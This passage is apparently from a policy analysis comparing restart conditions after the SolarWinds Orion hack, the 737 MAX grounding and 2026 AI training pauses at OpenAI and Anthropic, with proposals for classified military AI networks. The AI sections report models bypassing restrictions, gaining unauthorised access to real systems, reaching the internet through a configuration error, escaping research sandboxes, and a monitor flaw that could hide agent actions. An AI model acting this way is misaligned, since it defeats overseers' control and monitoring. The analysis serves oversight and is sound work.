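On 6 January 2021, 24 days after the order, CISA set conditions for bringing Orion back. If the malicious code had only sent its first automatic signals to the attackers, the agency could rebuild after conducting a thorough forensic investigation and reporting to CISA. If the attackers had gone further, the machines had to stay disconnected until the agency had consulted CISA. Agencies could use Orion on networks that had never run an affected version, provided they updated the software.

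The National Security Agency (NSA) had verified that the known malicious code was gone from the new version. Even so, every agency using it had to meet twelve conditions, some of which applied only to rebuilt systems. Agencies had to block Orion's traffic to the public internet, install later updates within 48 hours and keep logs for at least 180 days. Before rebuilding an affected machine, they had to change every credential it had used. They also had to formally accept the remaining risk. CISA warned that the attackers had spent a long time inside SolarWinds' process for building Orion and might know of flaws that nobody else had found.

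The worst-affected agencies had until 16 July 2021, 215 days after the order to disconnect, to finish removing the attackers. Any later discovery of attacker activity would start a new 90-day deadline. CISA (2021) published the detailed removal guidance only in May, five months after the order. For less seriously affected networks, CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* advised continued enhanced monitoring.

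The main weakness was that each agency investigated its own network. An agency with poor investigators might have missed further intrusions and judged itself ready to rebuild. CISA reduced this danger by requiring any agency that could neither do forensic analysis nor search for signs of an attack to assume that attackers had got in and find outside help.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people. In both crashes, software meant to prevent a stall had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, 616 days later.

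Aircraft didn't return to service as soon as the order was lifted. Boeing said US airlines first had to install the new software, separate certain wires, train the pilots and prepare each stored aircraft for flight. According to IndustryWeek, the FAA also had to approve each airline's training programme and individually certify every aircraft built since the grounding. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022) also separates the general clearance from the work on each aircraft. An airline could therefore have clearance for the model while some of its aircraft still didn't meet the conditions.

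Steve Dickson, the head of the FAA, took the new training and flew the Boeing 737 MAX for about two hours before clearing it. The flight showed his confidence in the aircraft, but two hours can't reveal a fault that appears on very few flights. Boeing planned to watch every MAX flight from a 24-hour control room after the aircraft returned to service, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. ends Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes* (2020).

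The FAA is legally separate from Boeing, but it had approved the original design. Flying magazine reports that victims' families and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader criticised the review and the FAA's alleged closeness to Boeing. Other countries didn't have to accept the FAA's judgement, and Europe's regulator waited until January 2021 to clear the aircraft.

### The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

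OpenAI's first restart of 2026 involved a model built to work alone for long periods. The company paused internal access after the model got around its restrictions. It then replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. One missed command timed out, but would otherwise have ended every program the model was allowed to stop on its machine, which a military operator might have considered serious. OpenAI restored only limited, monitored access.

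After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, and decided separately when each could resume. OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when moving work to more secure systems. It restarted smaller training runs before the largest one, which resumed on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September the company was still holding back some experimental runs. It said the largest run had restarted after new safety and security requirements were in place, but named no outside body that had checked them.

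Anthropic's pause followed three incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. That day, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the company had halted cyber evaluations that could reach the internet. For several weeks, Anthropic also paused higher-risk training environments, the sets of tasks in which a model practises. By 31 August, its internal and external cyber tests were running again, along with most of the training. Some environments stayed off until staff could review them by hand, and others until an improved monitor was ready.

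Before resuming external tests, Anthropic asked its partners to commit to checking before every evaluation that the test system was properly sealed, telling the model what was off limits, and using a monitor that ends the exercise if the model breaks those limits. But Anthropic resumed the tests before it had finished analysing the cause and before METR had begun its planned independent review. In a later analysis, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of such severe misbehaviour, and said it had added new tests.

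Reviews can fail, as an earlier pause at Anthropic shows. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10 per cent of them, and required every repaired one to pass a new review. But human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use. In a lockdown, reviewers would be under more pressure to dismiss warnings because commanders would be waiting for their systems.

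OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws. The company said it found no easy route out that would also have hidden the agents from its monitors.

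OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The day before the disclosure, METR and Redwood Research reported that during a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

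### Independence, clarity and speed

| Case | Who checked | Conditions | Time from stop to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion | CISA and the NSA, but agencies investigated themselves | Published before affected networks could return | At least 24 days; a 215-day deadline for the worst cases |
| 737 MAX | FAA | Published, and applied to each aircraft | 616 days, then work on each aircraft |
| OpenAI, July–August | OpenAI; no outside check named | Described in general terms | Two weeks for some training; until 28 August for the largest run |
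| Anthropic, July–August | Anthropic; outside review planned | Published after much of the work had resumed | Several weeks; some work still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI, September | OpenAI; no outside check named | Described 22 days after the restart | 11 days |

The Boeing 737 MAX had the most independent reviewer and took by far the longest to bring back, while OpenAI checked its own work and took the least time. Independence explains only part of the difference, because Boeing also had to redesign software and alter hundreds of aircraft, and airlines had to retrain their pilots. OpenAI could make most of its repairs on its own computers.

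CISA's conditions were the clearest. An outsider with access could check whether an agency had kept its logs for 180 days or installed an update within 48 hours. OpenAI mostly described what it had improved, without saying what result would have kept the training off. The return of Fable 5 in July had a more definite test, which was whether the new filter blocked the known bypass.

OpenAI's second pause is some evidence against relying on self-review. The company spent weeks strengthening the isolation of its research systems before restarting the large run on 28 August, but a research model reached the internet 23 days later. There is no public evidence that the restarted run was involved, and an outside reviewer might also have missed the configuration error. But a reviewer with no stake in the training schedule would have had less reason to accept the repairs quickly.

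### Restarting a classified network

CISA's emergency directives do not apply to the Pentagon or national security systems, so the military would need its own restart rules. The defence secretary could adopt most of the Orion conditions without new technology. An AI network would also need a trusted copy of each model and its settings, stored where neither the model nor an intruder could alter it.

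A unit's commander shouldn't decide alone when its system returns, because much of the danger falls on others. Suppose an early restart would save one brigade 50 units of harm, but there is a 10 per cent chance that an intruder is still in the system and would spread to all 20 brigades in the network, doing 40 units of harm to each. The brigade's own expected loss is 4 units, so its commander would want to restart. The expected loss across the network is 80 units, which is more than the 50 saved, so somebody responsible for all 20 brigades should refuse.

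The independent reviewer would be the hardest post to fill, because it requires a security clearance, technical skill and no responsibility for the mission. The NSA has the skill, as the Orion case showed, but it is part of the Defense Department. The Pentagon also has a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is separate from those that buy and build systems. Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half in May 2025, so it might not have enough people to review a whole network quickly. A team from another military service could help if it didn't use the same system.

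Pilots, airlines and foreign regulators could read the FAA's conditions for returning the Boeing 737 MAX to service and object to them, but very few people would be able to check the conditions for a secret targeting system. If headquarters writes those conditions before any emergency, a later reviewer can at least see whether somebody weakened them under pressure. Each waiver should record who approved it and why, so that cleared congressional auditors can examine it afterwards.

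Some systems will have to return before the review is complete, just as Marines could fly their grounded Ospreys in a crisis with a three-star general's permission. An emergency return should be limited in scope and duration. A missile-defence battery might come back with new credentials, no link to other AI systems, a separate monitor and permission to run for 24 hours. A senior officer outside the battery would have to renew that permission each day, after hearing what the investigators had found since the last renewal.
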